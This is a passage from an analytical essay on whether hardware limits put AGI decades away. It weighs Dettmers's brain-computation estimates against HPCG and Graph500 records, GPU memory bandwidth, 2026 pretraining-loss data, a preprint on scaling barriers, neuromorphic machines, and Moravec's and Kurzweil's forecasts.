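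Even a correct estimate of the computation needed to simulate neurons gives only an upper limit on what AGI needs, and Dettmers needed a lower limit to show that AGI is far away. Brain emulation has to reproduce whatever the cells do, while a system with the same abilities has to reproduce only the useful results and can take shortcuts. For example, a program can apply a large filter using the fast Fourier transform, which takes far fewer operations than the direct method. Byrnes replied to Dettmers's list of neglected biology that building AI inspired by the brain is much easier than understanding the brain, though he admitted that this was a clash of intuitions.

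Dettmers had anticipated this objection and thought it arrogant, since nobody understands how the brain learns. His best argument was that neurons need a lot of energy and animals have almost exactly as many as their diet can support, so evolution has probably optimised brains very thoroughly. That is a good reason to think the brain will be hard to beat on 20 watts. But evolution could build only with slow cells, and a design that saves energy in cells does not necessarily save operations on a machine with fast transistors and megawatts of power. He also objected that nobody can disprove that better algorithms are possible. That may be true, but his forecast depends on their being impossible.

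### The benchmark eleven years later

LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, now holds the HPCG record at 22.00 petaflop/s, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The top ten systems were unchanged on TOP500's November 2026 list. LineShine's score is 38 times Tianhe-2's, which is 5.2 doublings, or one every 2.1 years since 2015. The table compares the record with what each of Dettmers's growth rates would have produced by 2026.

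| Doubling time | Date for matching his brain estimate | HPCG record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 13 months | 2037 | about 840 petaflop/s |
| 1.8 years | 2053 | about 40 petaflop/s |
| 3 years | 2078 | about 7 petaflop/s |
| 2.1 years (actual) | 2059, if the pace continues | 22 petaflop/s |

The result falls between his middle and slow rates, closer to the middle one. But the growth was very uneven. The record took about five years to rise from Tianhe-2's score to the 16.00 petaflop/s of Japan's Fugaku, which the course notes *Week 14 — Exascale* date to 2020. That is nearly one doubling a year. Since then the record has risen by 38%, first to the 17.41 petaflop/s of America's El Capitan, which led in TOP500's *HPCG* (2025), and then to LineShine's 22.

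Dettmers was also right that moving data would improve more slowly than arithmetic. Between Tianhe-2 and LineShine, LINPACK performance rose 65-fold, from about 34 petaflop/s to 2,198, while HPCG performance rose 38-fold. The 2015 post has held up reasonably well as a forecast of supercomputer performance on a demanding benchmark.

AI has advanced much faster than this. One measure of its progress, from METR, is how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. According to the forum post *METR time horizons*, that time has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Tenfold growth is more than three doublings a year, while the HPCG record has doubled five times in eleven years.

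One reason for the difference is that the target was probably much too high. If Dettmers's figure were 50,000 times too large, the target would be 21.5 petaflop/s, which LineShine passed in June 2026. That one change to the model of a neuron would move the date from 2059 to 2026, a larger shift than the gap between the dates from his fast and middle growth rates.

Another reason is that AI training uses its chips much more efficiently than HPCG does. Training runs reach about 20% of their chips' theoretical peak, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), while LineShine reaches 0.8% of its peak on HPCG. Dettmers expected deep learning to do far worse than HPCG, because he thought it relied even more heavily on memory and networks. But training consists mostly of multiplying dense grids of numbers, which is closer to LINPACK. Developers also process many examples at once and schedule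 much of the communication to happen during the arithmetic.

This makes a large difference to the forecast. The data centre with 100,000 H100s from the first section has a peak of about 10^20 FLOP per second. At 20% of that peak, it falls short of Dettmers's brain figure by a factor of 54, or fewer than six doublings. LineShine's HPCG score falls short by a factor of 49,000, or nearly sixteen doublings. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since AI training uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer and HPCG uses 64-bit numbers, but there is no sign that intelligence needs the extra precision.

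TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts. At its efficiency on HPCG, reaching 10^21 operations per second would take about two million megawatts, more than half of the electricity the world generates. H100 chips running at 20% of their peak would need about 3,800 megawatts to reach the same speed, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Building such a system would be very expensive but physically possible.

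Most AI development also no longer happens on supercomputers. Governments build many of them for physics, weather and engineering. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought that LineShine's first place might reflect China's wish for self-sufficiency more than its position in AI.

A forecast that computers will reach a certain level of computing power in 2078 can therefore be roughly right about hardware but badly wrong about AGI, if AGI does not need that much. Dettmers expected computer vision to stay far from human ability for a long time. As an example, he said he could tell how much water and sun a plant needed from its appearance, even without knowing its name, which deep learning systems could not do. Ordinary chatbots now answer such questions from a photograph, on hardware far below his threshold. The abilities that AI still lacks might need far more computation than the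 ones it has, but the 2015 calculation is not evidence for this, because it estimates the computation of the whole brain and not of any particular ability.

### The 2025 post: from "after 2080" to "never"

In forum comments between the two posts, Dettmers had begun to argue that AGI was impossible rather than delayed. He argued that the brain packs far more computation into its volume than any classical computer ever will, because silicon that dense would overheat and nobody could manufacture it. By 2021 he believed AGI was physically impossible on classical computers. Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) gives the full argument, this time without estimating the brain's FLOP per second.

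Dettmers's argument starts from the difficulty of moving data. A processor keeps recently used data in small memories called caches. The larger caches use the same technology as the smaller ones, but they are slower because they are farther from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic much more than they improve data movement, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers says that engineers could easily build a chip capable of 10 exaflop/s, or 10^19 FLOP per second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough. The problem is already visible on an H100, which can do roughly 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number from its main memory.

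He then claims that, in general, steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose each step forward in AI takes ten times as much computation as the last. If chips deliver ten times as much computation per dollar by each new step, every step costs the same. If chips stop improving, a $1 billion step is followed by steps that cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Dettmers thinks AI developers used to be in the first situation and are now in the second.

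Dettmers argued that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers could add only once, such as special circuits for matrix multiplication, faster memory stacked close to the processor, and numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 lets a chip do more operations with the same circuits and bandwidth, but two more halvings would leave a single bit. Dettmers, who works in this field, argued that the best formats were already in use. He expected improvements in how chips are linked within racks to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thought scaling as a whole had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

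He also thinks better ideas will not help much. He considers the transformer, the design behind current language models, close to physically optimal because it combines local computation and the gathering of distant information in about the simplest way possible. New ideas in a crowded field also tend to be refinements of old ones, so they bring smaller and smaller gains. The same limits would apply to an AI that tried to improve itself.

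Dettmers's 2025 claim, made in the heading "AGI Will Never Happen, and Superintelligence Is a Fantasy", is much stronger than his 2015 one. It partly depends on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He thinks robots will have little impact because data about the physical world is too expensive to collect, factories already have efficient specialised machines, and many other tasks are not worth automating, such as unloading a dishwasher, which takes two minutes. But a task that is not worth automating may still be possible to automate. The argument about robots is also irrelevant to definitions that cover only cognitive work, such as those of Google DeepMind and the Forecasting Research Institute.

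If chips stopped improving and scaling soon became unaffordable, AI would level off, but for cognitive work this would rule out AGI only if AGI lies above that level. The argument doesn't show that it does, because the 2025 post doesn't estimate how much computation AGI needs and the 2015 estimate is much too high to settle the question. Chips could also keep getting cheaper without getting faster, as manufacturers gained experience and built larger factories.

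In January 2026 Dettmers wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that with their help he could write a four-page grant proposal in about an hour and a half. But after spending more than 100 hours on an AI system for email, he found that ordinary Gmail was faster. He expects AI to spread through the economy as computers did, with value coming more from wide use than from ever stronger models.

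### Dan Fu's reply: how much performance goes unused

A week later, Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, published a summary of a reply by Dan Fu, who leads its work on low-level GPU programs. Fu accepted that the constraints are real but argued that today's systems are far from reaching them. Training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used only about 20% of the arithmetic that their chips could theoretically do, and the share is often below 10% when models answer users.

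Fu also pointed out that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older hardware. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had barely begun to produce models, so even a complete stop in chip design would take time to affect AI. He mentioned training with 4-bit numbers as another source of gains, and said models were already helping people write fast GPU programs.

Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five, or 2.3 doublings, but no real system reaches 100%. Going from 20% to 40% gives one doubling, and for answering users, going from 5% to 40% gives three. These rough estimates make "one or two years" look too confident, though the remaining gains are limited. Low utilisation also partly supports Dettmers, since chips are idle largely because they are waiting for data. Fu's reply works best as an objection to the date of the supposed limit. Neither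 Dettmers nor Fu can determine from hardware figures whether AGI will arrive before that limit.

### Did scaling stall? The loss data of 2026

Many people shared Dettmers's doubts about scaling at the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines declaring scaling dead, which the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm. Dettmers found the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and thought Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau.

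A year later, OpenAI published data that bear directly on this. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Their loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly they predict. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's own record of progress in this kind of prediction and argued that such progress is the key to understanding progress in AI as a whole.

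*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next piece of text, and 0.76 to 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record of pretraining loss for METR. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same collection of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines, in which the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.08, the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, takes more than three and a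 half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one.

The acceleration is surprising even to people who believe in scaling. Early studies of language models found that loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of computation, which fits Dettmers's rule that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. If that exponent holds here, a fall from 0.91 at the earlier rate needs about 1.6 times as much effective computation each year, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. A fall from about 0.85 at the later rate needs nearly 60 times as much each year, and no company's supply of chips grows that fast.

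Better algorithms could account for much of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research consists of getting more from the same computation. That would be consistent with Dettmers's claim about GPUs but contradict his view that new ideas can bring only small gains.

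gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. In that case the steep line is mostly catching up, and it will flatten. But then the slow progress that came before was partly an engineering failure at one company and not a sign of physical limits. The two explanations are compatible, and the published record cannot separate them, because it does not show how much computation each model used. At Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published a second record, in which the loss also falls over time.

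The plateau that Dettmers suspected did not happen. His forecast that scaling had one or two years left can't be judged yet, because the second year ends in December 2027. Progress could still halt in 2027 after being rapid in 2026, though Pachocki thinks that AI itself could produce a large number of pretraining advances by then.

The loss data also leave out much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers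 began to use more of this training and let models reason at length before answering. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

AI could keep improving even if pretraining does stall, which weakens the argument. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models with public weights and the same pretraining loss. Newer models still scored higher, and their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best public models overall (95% range: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a stall in pretraining would roughly halve the speed of AI progress but not stop it.

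The steep fall in loss has not yet produced an equally steep rise in measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break in their trends at the point where the loss trend breaks. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. The sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore does not show that AGI is approaching seven times faster. A measure of how well a model predicts code also cannot show whether robots will learn physical work, which Dettmers's definition of AGI requires.

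## Counting connections: whether computers can move data as the brain does

Dettmers's best point about hardware was that chips can do arithmetic faster than memory can supply the numbers. This leads to the strongest hardware version of the parallelism argument, which is that even if computers do enough operations per second to match a brain, they cannot carry enough signals along enough connections at the same time.

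A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it. When a signal arrives, it passes on a stronger or weaker version without the cell having to look anything up. All of the brain's 10^14 synapses can do this at once. A GPU keeps its weights in memory chips next to the processor and has to fetch each weight before using it. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes and can read 3.35 terabytes a second. That is under 2,000 bytes per clock cycle, so reading its whole memory once takes more than 40 million cycles. If a network is too large for one GPU, signals between its parts also have to pass through cables and switches.

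### The brain's score on a supercomputer benchmark

The Graph500 benchmark tests supercomputers on this kind of work. The computer builds a random network of points and links, picks a starting point, and searches outward until it has found every point it can reach. Its score is the number of links it follows each second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS). Because the network is irregular, the search jumps unpredictably around memory, and the data it needs next is often on another chip.

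AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) gives an estimate of the same quantity for the brain. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had two reasons for choosing this measure. Signals between neurons are much easier to count than "operations" inside them, since nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. Communication also seems to be expensive for brains, which spend at least 10% of their energy on it by AI Impacts' reckoning. A brain cannot run the benchmark, but, as AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* explains, it is already a network, and researchers can estimate how many of its links carry a signal each second:

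TEPS = number of synapses × average signals per synapse per second

Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per second gives 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The figure used in earlier sections, 10^14 (100 trillion) signals per second, lies inside this range. Most of the uncertainty comes from the firing rate, for which the high estimate is 20 times the low one.

The best computer at the time was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 23.8 trillion TEPS. That was above the low end of the brain's range, and the high end was 27 times greater. So seven years before Krohn said that computers were nowhere near the brain's parallelism, one machine was arguably within a factor of thirty of it on the measure that favours brains most.

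The comparison assumes that signals within a neuron can be ignored and that each spike is equivalent to following one link. A point in the benchmark has 32 links on average, while a neuron has several thousand. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links. A random network should be harder to handle than a brain, where many connections are short and a computer could keep neighbouring neurons together. However, a search program can skip links to points it has already found and still get credit for them in the benchmark, while a program simulating a brain has to deliver every signal.

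### Eleven years of records and prices

Fugaku, which also once led the HPCG list, held the record for several years. In June 2025 Graph500 listed it at 204 trillion TEPS, using 152,064 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine). That November a cluster of 8,192 H100s in Dallas reached 410 trillion, according to Nvidia. Fugaku fell to second place, according to RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for "Fugaku" (November 2025)* (2025). The new record is well above the middle of the brain's range and about two-thirds of the way to the top.

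The way Nvidia's engineers achieved this is relevant to the argument, because GPUs had a reputation for being bad at irregular work. Older programs moved pieces of the network from node to node, which jammed the connections as the network grew. The new program leaves the data where it is and sends small messages telling the chip that holds it what to do. Hundreds of thousands of threads on each GPU send these messages at the same time, and the software bundles them together so that the cables carry fewer, larger packets. The cluster searched a network with 35 trillion links in about 85 milliseconds. (The brain has at least three times as many links, so it would need a larger share of the cluster's memory.)

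The record grew 17-fold in eleven years, doubling every 2.7 years, which is slower than HPCG grew. Prices have improved even less. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* puts the 2015 price of a billion TEPS at $0.26 an hour, counting only hardware and energy, and assumes that a dollar would buy ten times as many TEPS every four years. On that basis, matching a brain cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015 and would fall below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

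Each H100 in the record cluster contributed about 50 billion TEPS. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists rental prices from $1.38 to $11.68 per H100 per hour in March 2026. The table uses the lowest price.

| | 2015 | 2026, on AI Impacts' trend | 2026, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion TEPS for one hour | $0.26 | $0.0005 | $0.03 |
| Low end of the brain's range, per hour | $4,700 | about $8 | about $500 |
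| High end of the brain's range, per hour | $170,000 | about $300 | about $18,000 |

The cheapest rental price is close to the cost of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most expensive AI cluster of June 2025, used over $7 billion of equipment. It had about 200,000 GPUs, so each one cost about $35,000 with its share of the network, or $1.33 an hour over three years. The ninefold improvement since 2015 is therefore probably real, but AI Impacts expected more than 500-fold.

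If the price keeps falling ninefold every eleven years, the low end of the brain's range will cost $100 an hour in about 2034 and the high end in about 2051. This calculation comes closer than any other in the debate to supporting "decades", but it extrapolates from only two prices, and the $100 threshold tests whether a machine is cheap, not whether anyone can build it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows five times the cost of human labour, so the low end would already be cheap enough to replace someone who costs $100 an hour.

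Most of the energy goes to traffic between nodes. A single Chinese node leads Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, with 1.06 trillion TEPS on 167 watts. That is as fast as 21 of the H100s in the record cluster. The network it searched was about 2,000 times smaller than the cluster's and fitted on one node, so no signals had to travel between nodes. It achieved nearly 90 times as many TEPS per watt as the cluster, counting only the power of the cluster's GPUs. The brain, at 10^14 signals per second on 20 watts, is about 800 times as efficient as the Chinese node.

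### Fitting the brain's synapses onto GPUs

If one byte, which can take 256 values, is enough to store the strength of a synapse, then 10^14 synapses need 100 terabytes. A recent GPU such as Nvidia's B200 has about 200 gigabytes of memory, so 500 of them can hold it all. Each GPU can read 8 terabytes a second, enough to read its entire memory 40 times a second. Each synapse carries about one signal a second on average, so the GPUs have roughly 40 times the memory bandwidth they need.

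This estimate is too low for a brain-like network, because the computer also has to store which neuron each synapse leads to. With 86 billion neurons spread over 500 GPUs, each GPU holds 172 million, and identifying one of them takes nearly four bytes. That raises the total to about 500 terabytes and 2,500 GPUs. An ordinary artificial network doesn't need this extra memory, because a weight's position in the grid already shows which units it connects.

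The margin of 40 also shrinks when the reads are scattered. Memory chips deliver data quickly only when it is read in long consecutive stretches, and a program that reads from scattered locations may get 1% to 10% of the full rate. Delivering one signal per synapse per second takes 2.5% of the full rate, so the computer might just keep up or might run a few times too slowly.

The traffic between chips depends less on the number of chips than on how the network is laid out across them. Together, the neurons fire about 86 billion times a second, and each firing sends a message that needs five bytes to identify its sender. If all 500 chips had to receive every message, each would take in 430 gigabytes a second, while a fast link between servers carries 50 to 100. But most connections in the brain are short. If engineers put neighbouring neurons on the same chip, so that a typical neuron's targets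 lie on only ten chips, each chip receives less than 9 gigabytes a second.

Communication delay also limits how fast a simulation can run. A message takes a few microseconds to cross a data centre, and a round in which hundreds of chips exchange messages takes longer. The brain's fastest synapses take about a millisecond, so the chips can exchange messages quickly enough to keep pace with a living brain. They could not run a thousand times faster, because each round would then have to finish in a microsecond. Computers lose most of the advantage of their fast transistors because their memory and processing are separate, but hardware that large companies already own could still run a simulation at roughly human speed.

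### Three barriers in a 2026 preprint

*The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a single-author preprint, makes the most formal case against brain-scale computation on ordinary chips. It describes three "scaling barriers" and argues that GPUs are the wrong material for emulating a brain.

The first barrier is that a flat chip has less room for wiring than a three-dimensional structure like the brain. A cube of a million units has 100 along each edge, so a cut through the middle exposes a 100 × 100 face that about 10,000 connections can cross. A flat square of a million units has 1,000 along each side, so only 1,000 connections can cross a line through the middle. In general, N units have room for about N^(2/3) crossings in three dimensions and N^(1/2) in two, a ratio of N^(1/6), which is 10 for a million units. A flat chip that imitates a fully wired cube therefore needs about N^(1/6) rounds to send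 the messages that the cube can send across its middle in one.

This scaling comes from well-established theory about chip layout from around 1980. The preprint then multiplies the ratio by F, the number of connections per neuron (about 7,000), to get a lower bound of N^(1/6) × F extra data movements per time step. The abstract instead gives N^(2/3) × F, which does not match the derivation and is almost 300,000 times larger for the brain. With 86 billion neurons, N^(1/6) is about 66, but the preprint uses 660, so its result of 4.6 million is ten times too high. The preprint also applies a bound derived for the whole network to each neuron separately, without giving a reason.

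The factor F is an assumption too. A nerve fibre that crosses the brain carries one signal and branches on the far side, and a computer can likewise send one message and copy it on arrival. The bound also applies to one flat chip, while a data centre contains thousands of chips in racks, with cables running in all three dimensions. Little traffic crosses the middle of the brain. The corpus callosum, the main bundle between its two halves, has about 200 million fibres. At one signal a second and five bytes per signal, they carry one gigabyte a second, and a single data-centre cable could carry fifty times as much.

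The second barrier is memory bandwidth. Each time a neuron fires, the computer has to update all of its targets, so the bandwidth is at least

N × f × F × b,

where f is the firing rate and b the number of bytes per update. With one firing a second and eight bytes, the total is 4.8 × 10^15 bytes per second, or about 1,400 times what an H100 can read. The formula is sound for a program that works this way, but some of the inputs are high. Multiplying N by F gives 6 × 10^14 synapses, six times the number stated elsewhere in the preprint, and eight bytes assumes 32-bit numbers. More importantly, 1,400 is the shortfall of *one* GPU. The preprint's estimate of 20 to 30 years, which is based on the lower firing rate of 0.1 per second, is the time until a single GPU could do the job. With 1,400 GPUs the bandwidth is there today, and with scattered reads the number is between 14,000 and 140,000.

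The third barrier, energy, contains the largest error. The preprint puts the H100 at about 60 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, assuming it does 10^13 operations a second on 700 watts. The true rate is about 10^15, and *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the same figure, so an operation takes 0.7 picojoules. At 10^14 operations a second, the arithmetic needs 70 watts, not 6,000. The brain uses about 0.2 picojoules per signal, so the preprint's 300-fold gap shrinks to less than fourfold.

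For fetching the weights, however, the preprint cites 640 picojoules per 64-bit word read from a separate memory chip. If every signal needs such a read, the power comes to 64 kilowatts, more than 3,000 times the brain's 20 watts. This agrees with the bottom of the preprint's range of 60 kilowatts to 6 megawatts, although the abstract gives only the top. Computers probably are decades from matching the brain's efficiency at fetching weights. But at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 64 kilowatts costs about $6 an hour, and even 6 megawatts costs $600 an hour.

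To get around these barriers, the author proposes a machine that combines two technologies. Stacks of at least ten layers of circuits would store synaptic weights and process signals in the same place, as neurons do. Light would carry signals over longer distances, with a hundred or more colours in each channel, so that one source could reach many destinations at once. The first device is meant to have a billion neurons, about 1% as many as the brain, and use at most 500 watts. Nobody has built one. Heat is hard to remove from so many layers. Optical memory is not ready, so the weights would have to stay in electronic circuits. At the same power per neuron, a machine with as many neurons as the brain could draw 43 kilowatts, not much less than the preprint's lowest estimate for GPUs.

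Brain emulation on GPUs may still be possible. The preprint says a cluster of 10,000 to a million GPUs could overcome all three barriers by brute force, but calls this impractical. Companies are already building clusters of that size for other reasons. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts.

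### Emulating a brain or matching its abilities

All of these figures are for emulating the brain. As with Dettmers's estimate for the brain, a system with the same abilities could need much less, because its designers can choose connections that suit their machines. AI Impacts noted in 2015 that a different architecture might have different bottlenecks. *The Dimensionality Gap* leaves open whether transformers or new algorithms could reach AGI on GPUs. In an investigation for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, Joseph Carlsmith asked how much computing power is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, rather than to copy it.

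Designers have used this freedom to arrange weights in grids, to use each weight for many inputs each time a chip fetches it, and to plan the traffic between chips. DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, has many separate blocks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The blocks sit on different GPUs, so every GPU has to exchange data with many others, somewhat as distant brain regions do. In a training benchmark in June 2026, Nvidia ran this model on 8,192 GPUs and scheduled the exchanges to happen while the chips were calculating, so they added little to the running time.

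Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, worked out this trade-off over more than a decade. In the early 2010s he compared a GPU with a hypothetical circuit wired like the cortex but running at transistor speed. GPUs of the time could read about one ten-millionth of their memory per tick, while the circuit could use all of its memory at every tick. He concluded that GPUs would be about a million times slower than the circuit. Since the circuit would be about a million times faster than a living cortex, GPUs could still simulate a cortex "at maybe normal human speed". The simulation would have needed 100,000 GPUs to hold 100 terabytes. Now 500 GPUs can hold that much and still read all of it a few dozen times a second.

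Twelve years later, after GPT-4, Cannell thought the analysis explained which kind of AI had succeeded. The brain is a recurrent network, in which activity at each moment feeds into the next. A GPU running a large recurrent network for a single stream of experience has to fetch every weight again at each step and uses it only once. An H100 then performs two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, in the time it could perform about 600. A transformer in training processes all positions of a text together, so it can use each weight thousands of times per fetch. Cannell concluded that GPU clusters cannot run large brain-like networks at high speed but can run smaller transformers very fast, perhaps 10,000 times as fast.

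In Cannell's view, transformers have two drawbacks: they are less universal because they give up recurrence, and GPUs speed up their training far more than their use. A model has to produce each token, or piece of text, before it can start on the next. If its weights fill the chips' memory, and the chips can read that memory 40 times a second, the model can produce at most 40 tokens a second in sequence. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a similar limit of about 50, though the same chips can serve many users at once. Cannell considered these drawbacks the main obstacles to AGI at the current scale of training, but he expected them not to last long. So someone can accept nearly all of the data-movement argument and still reject the conclusion that AGI is decades away.

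In a later online discussion, one participant drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same facts, arguing that a system's abilities depend on how its parts are connected. To understand and act in a three-dimensional world as animals do, a system might need an enormous number of synapses, with many long-distance links and only a few steps between any two neurons. Go programs would not be a counterexample, since a small flat board does not require such a network. If this is right, current hardware would be weakest at physical skills, which fits the slow progress of robots. But that slow progress has other possible causes, such as the lack of training data that Dettmers pointed to, and nobody has identified a useful ability that a brain-like network can learn and a regular one cannot. The participant also concluded only that a person with one or two GPUs could not build anything dangerous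 this way, which is a narrower claim than that AGI is decades away.

### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers process data where they store it, as the brain does, and their artificial neurons usually stay idle until a signal arrives. Intel's Loihi 2 chip has about a million neurons and uses about one watt. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in Hala Point, a research machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University in China presented in 2025, has about two billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 watts. Its builders have used it to simulate parts of animal brains and to run a DeepSeek language model on reasoning problems.

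Two billion neurons is more than 2% of the number in a human brain, but 100 billion synapses is only a thousandth of the brain's total. Synapses are the better measure of size because they take up most of the memory. If Hala Point grew to 10^14 synapses at the same power per synapse, it would draw about two megawatts, while the 2,500 GPUs in the example above would draw between two and three. The largest neuromorphic machines are efficient when most of their neurons are inactive, but at brain scale they would not yet clearly use less total power than GPUs.

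Chips can also keep memory close to arithmetic without imitating neurons. IBM's NorthPole chip stores all of its weights beside its arithmetic units and runs ordinary neural networks. IBM used 16 of these chips to run a language model with three billion weights in less than a millisecond per token. Cerebras sells a chip the size of a dinner plate that stores 44 gigabytes on the same piece of silicon as its processors. It can read its entire memory nearly 500,000 times a second, while the B200 can read its own 40 times. However, that memory takes up expensive chip area, and storing 100 terabytes would require more than 2,000 Cerebras chips.

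No leading AI model depends on neuromorphic hardware. Companies train and run these models on GPUs, or on chips such as Google's TPUs that are even more specialised for multiplying dense grids of numbers.

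## Forecasts that use the brain's computing power as a yardstick

GPUs can already match many estimates of the brain's computing power, though they use far more electricity to do it. Since the 1970s, forecasters have treated the date of that match as a clue to when AGI will arrive. They estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, project when people will be able to afford a computer that fast, and add some time for the software. As a formula,

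date of AGI = today + d × log₂(B/C) + S,

where B is the brain's speed, C is the speed that a chosen budget buys today, d is the time C takes to double, and S is the extra wait for software. The middle term is the same calculation as in the cost version of the parallelism argument, with B/C as the shortfall. B is only a total, so it makes no difference to the formula whether the operations happen all at once or one after another.

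If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by less than seven years. A tenfold change in the budget moves it by the same amount.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such forecasts when he found that a mainframe computer was much too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his estimates changed over the next thirty years.

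| Period | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | When it would be fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories make | In about 20 years |
| Late 1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

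His estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold, which accounts for about 13 years of delay at two years per doubling. The rest came mostly from reducing the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which adds more than 20 doublings.

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) bases its estimate of 10^14 instructions a second on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec reasoned that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and multiplying by that ratio gives 10^14.

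Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a general-purpose computer doing 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, or one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, since nobody had measured that fraction.

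By 1998 the fastest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target. He expected nobody to use them for AI, because he thought it made no sense to devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person. He was wrong about that, since companies now spend billions of dollars on a single AI cluster. His hardware forecast was much more accurate. Gaming GPUs costing $1,000 to $2,000 reached about 10^14 low-precision operations a second in the early 2020s.

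Moravec thought software would keep pace with hardware because it had done so in robotics, where computers running a million instructions a second could follow a white line and computers a hundred times faster could follow a road. But in *Rise of the Robots*, he still expected a delay, with machines running 10^14 instructions a second starting to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after they became cheap.

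In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He also wrote that the brain gets its "prodigious powers" from its "extremely parallel organization in three dimensions". So one of the best-known advocates of short timelines accepted the premise that the brain depends on parallelism, but he expected manufacturers to build parallel hardware too.

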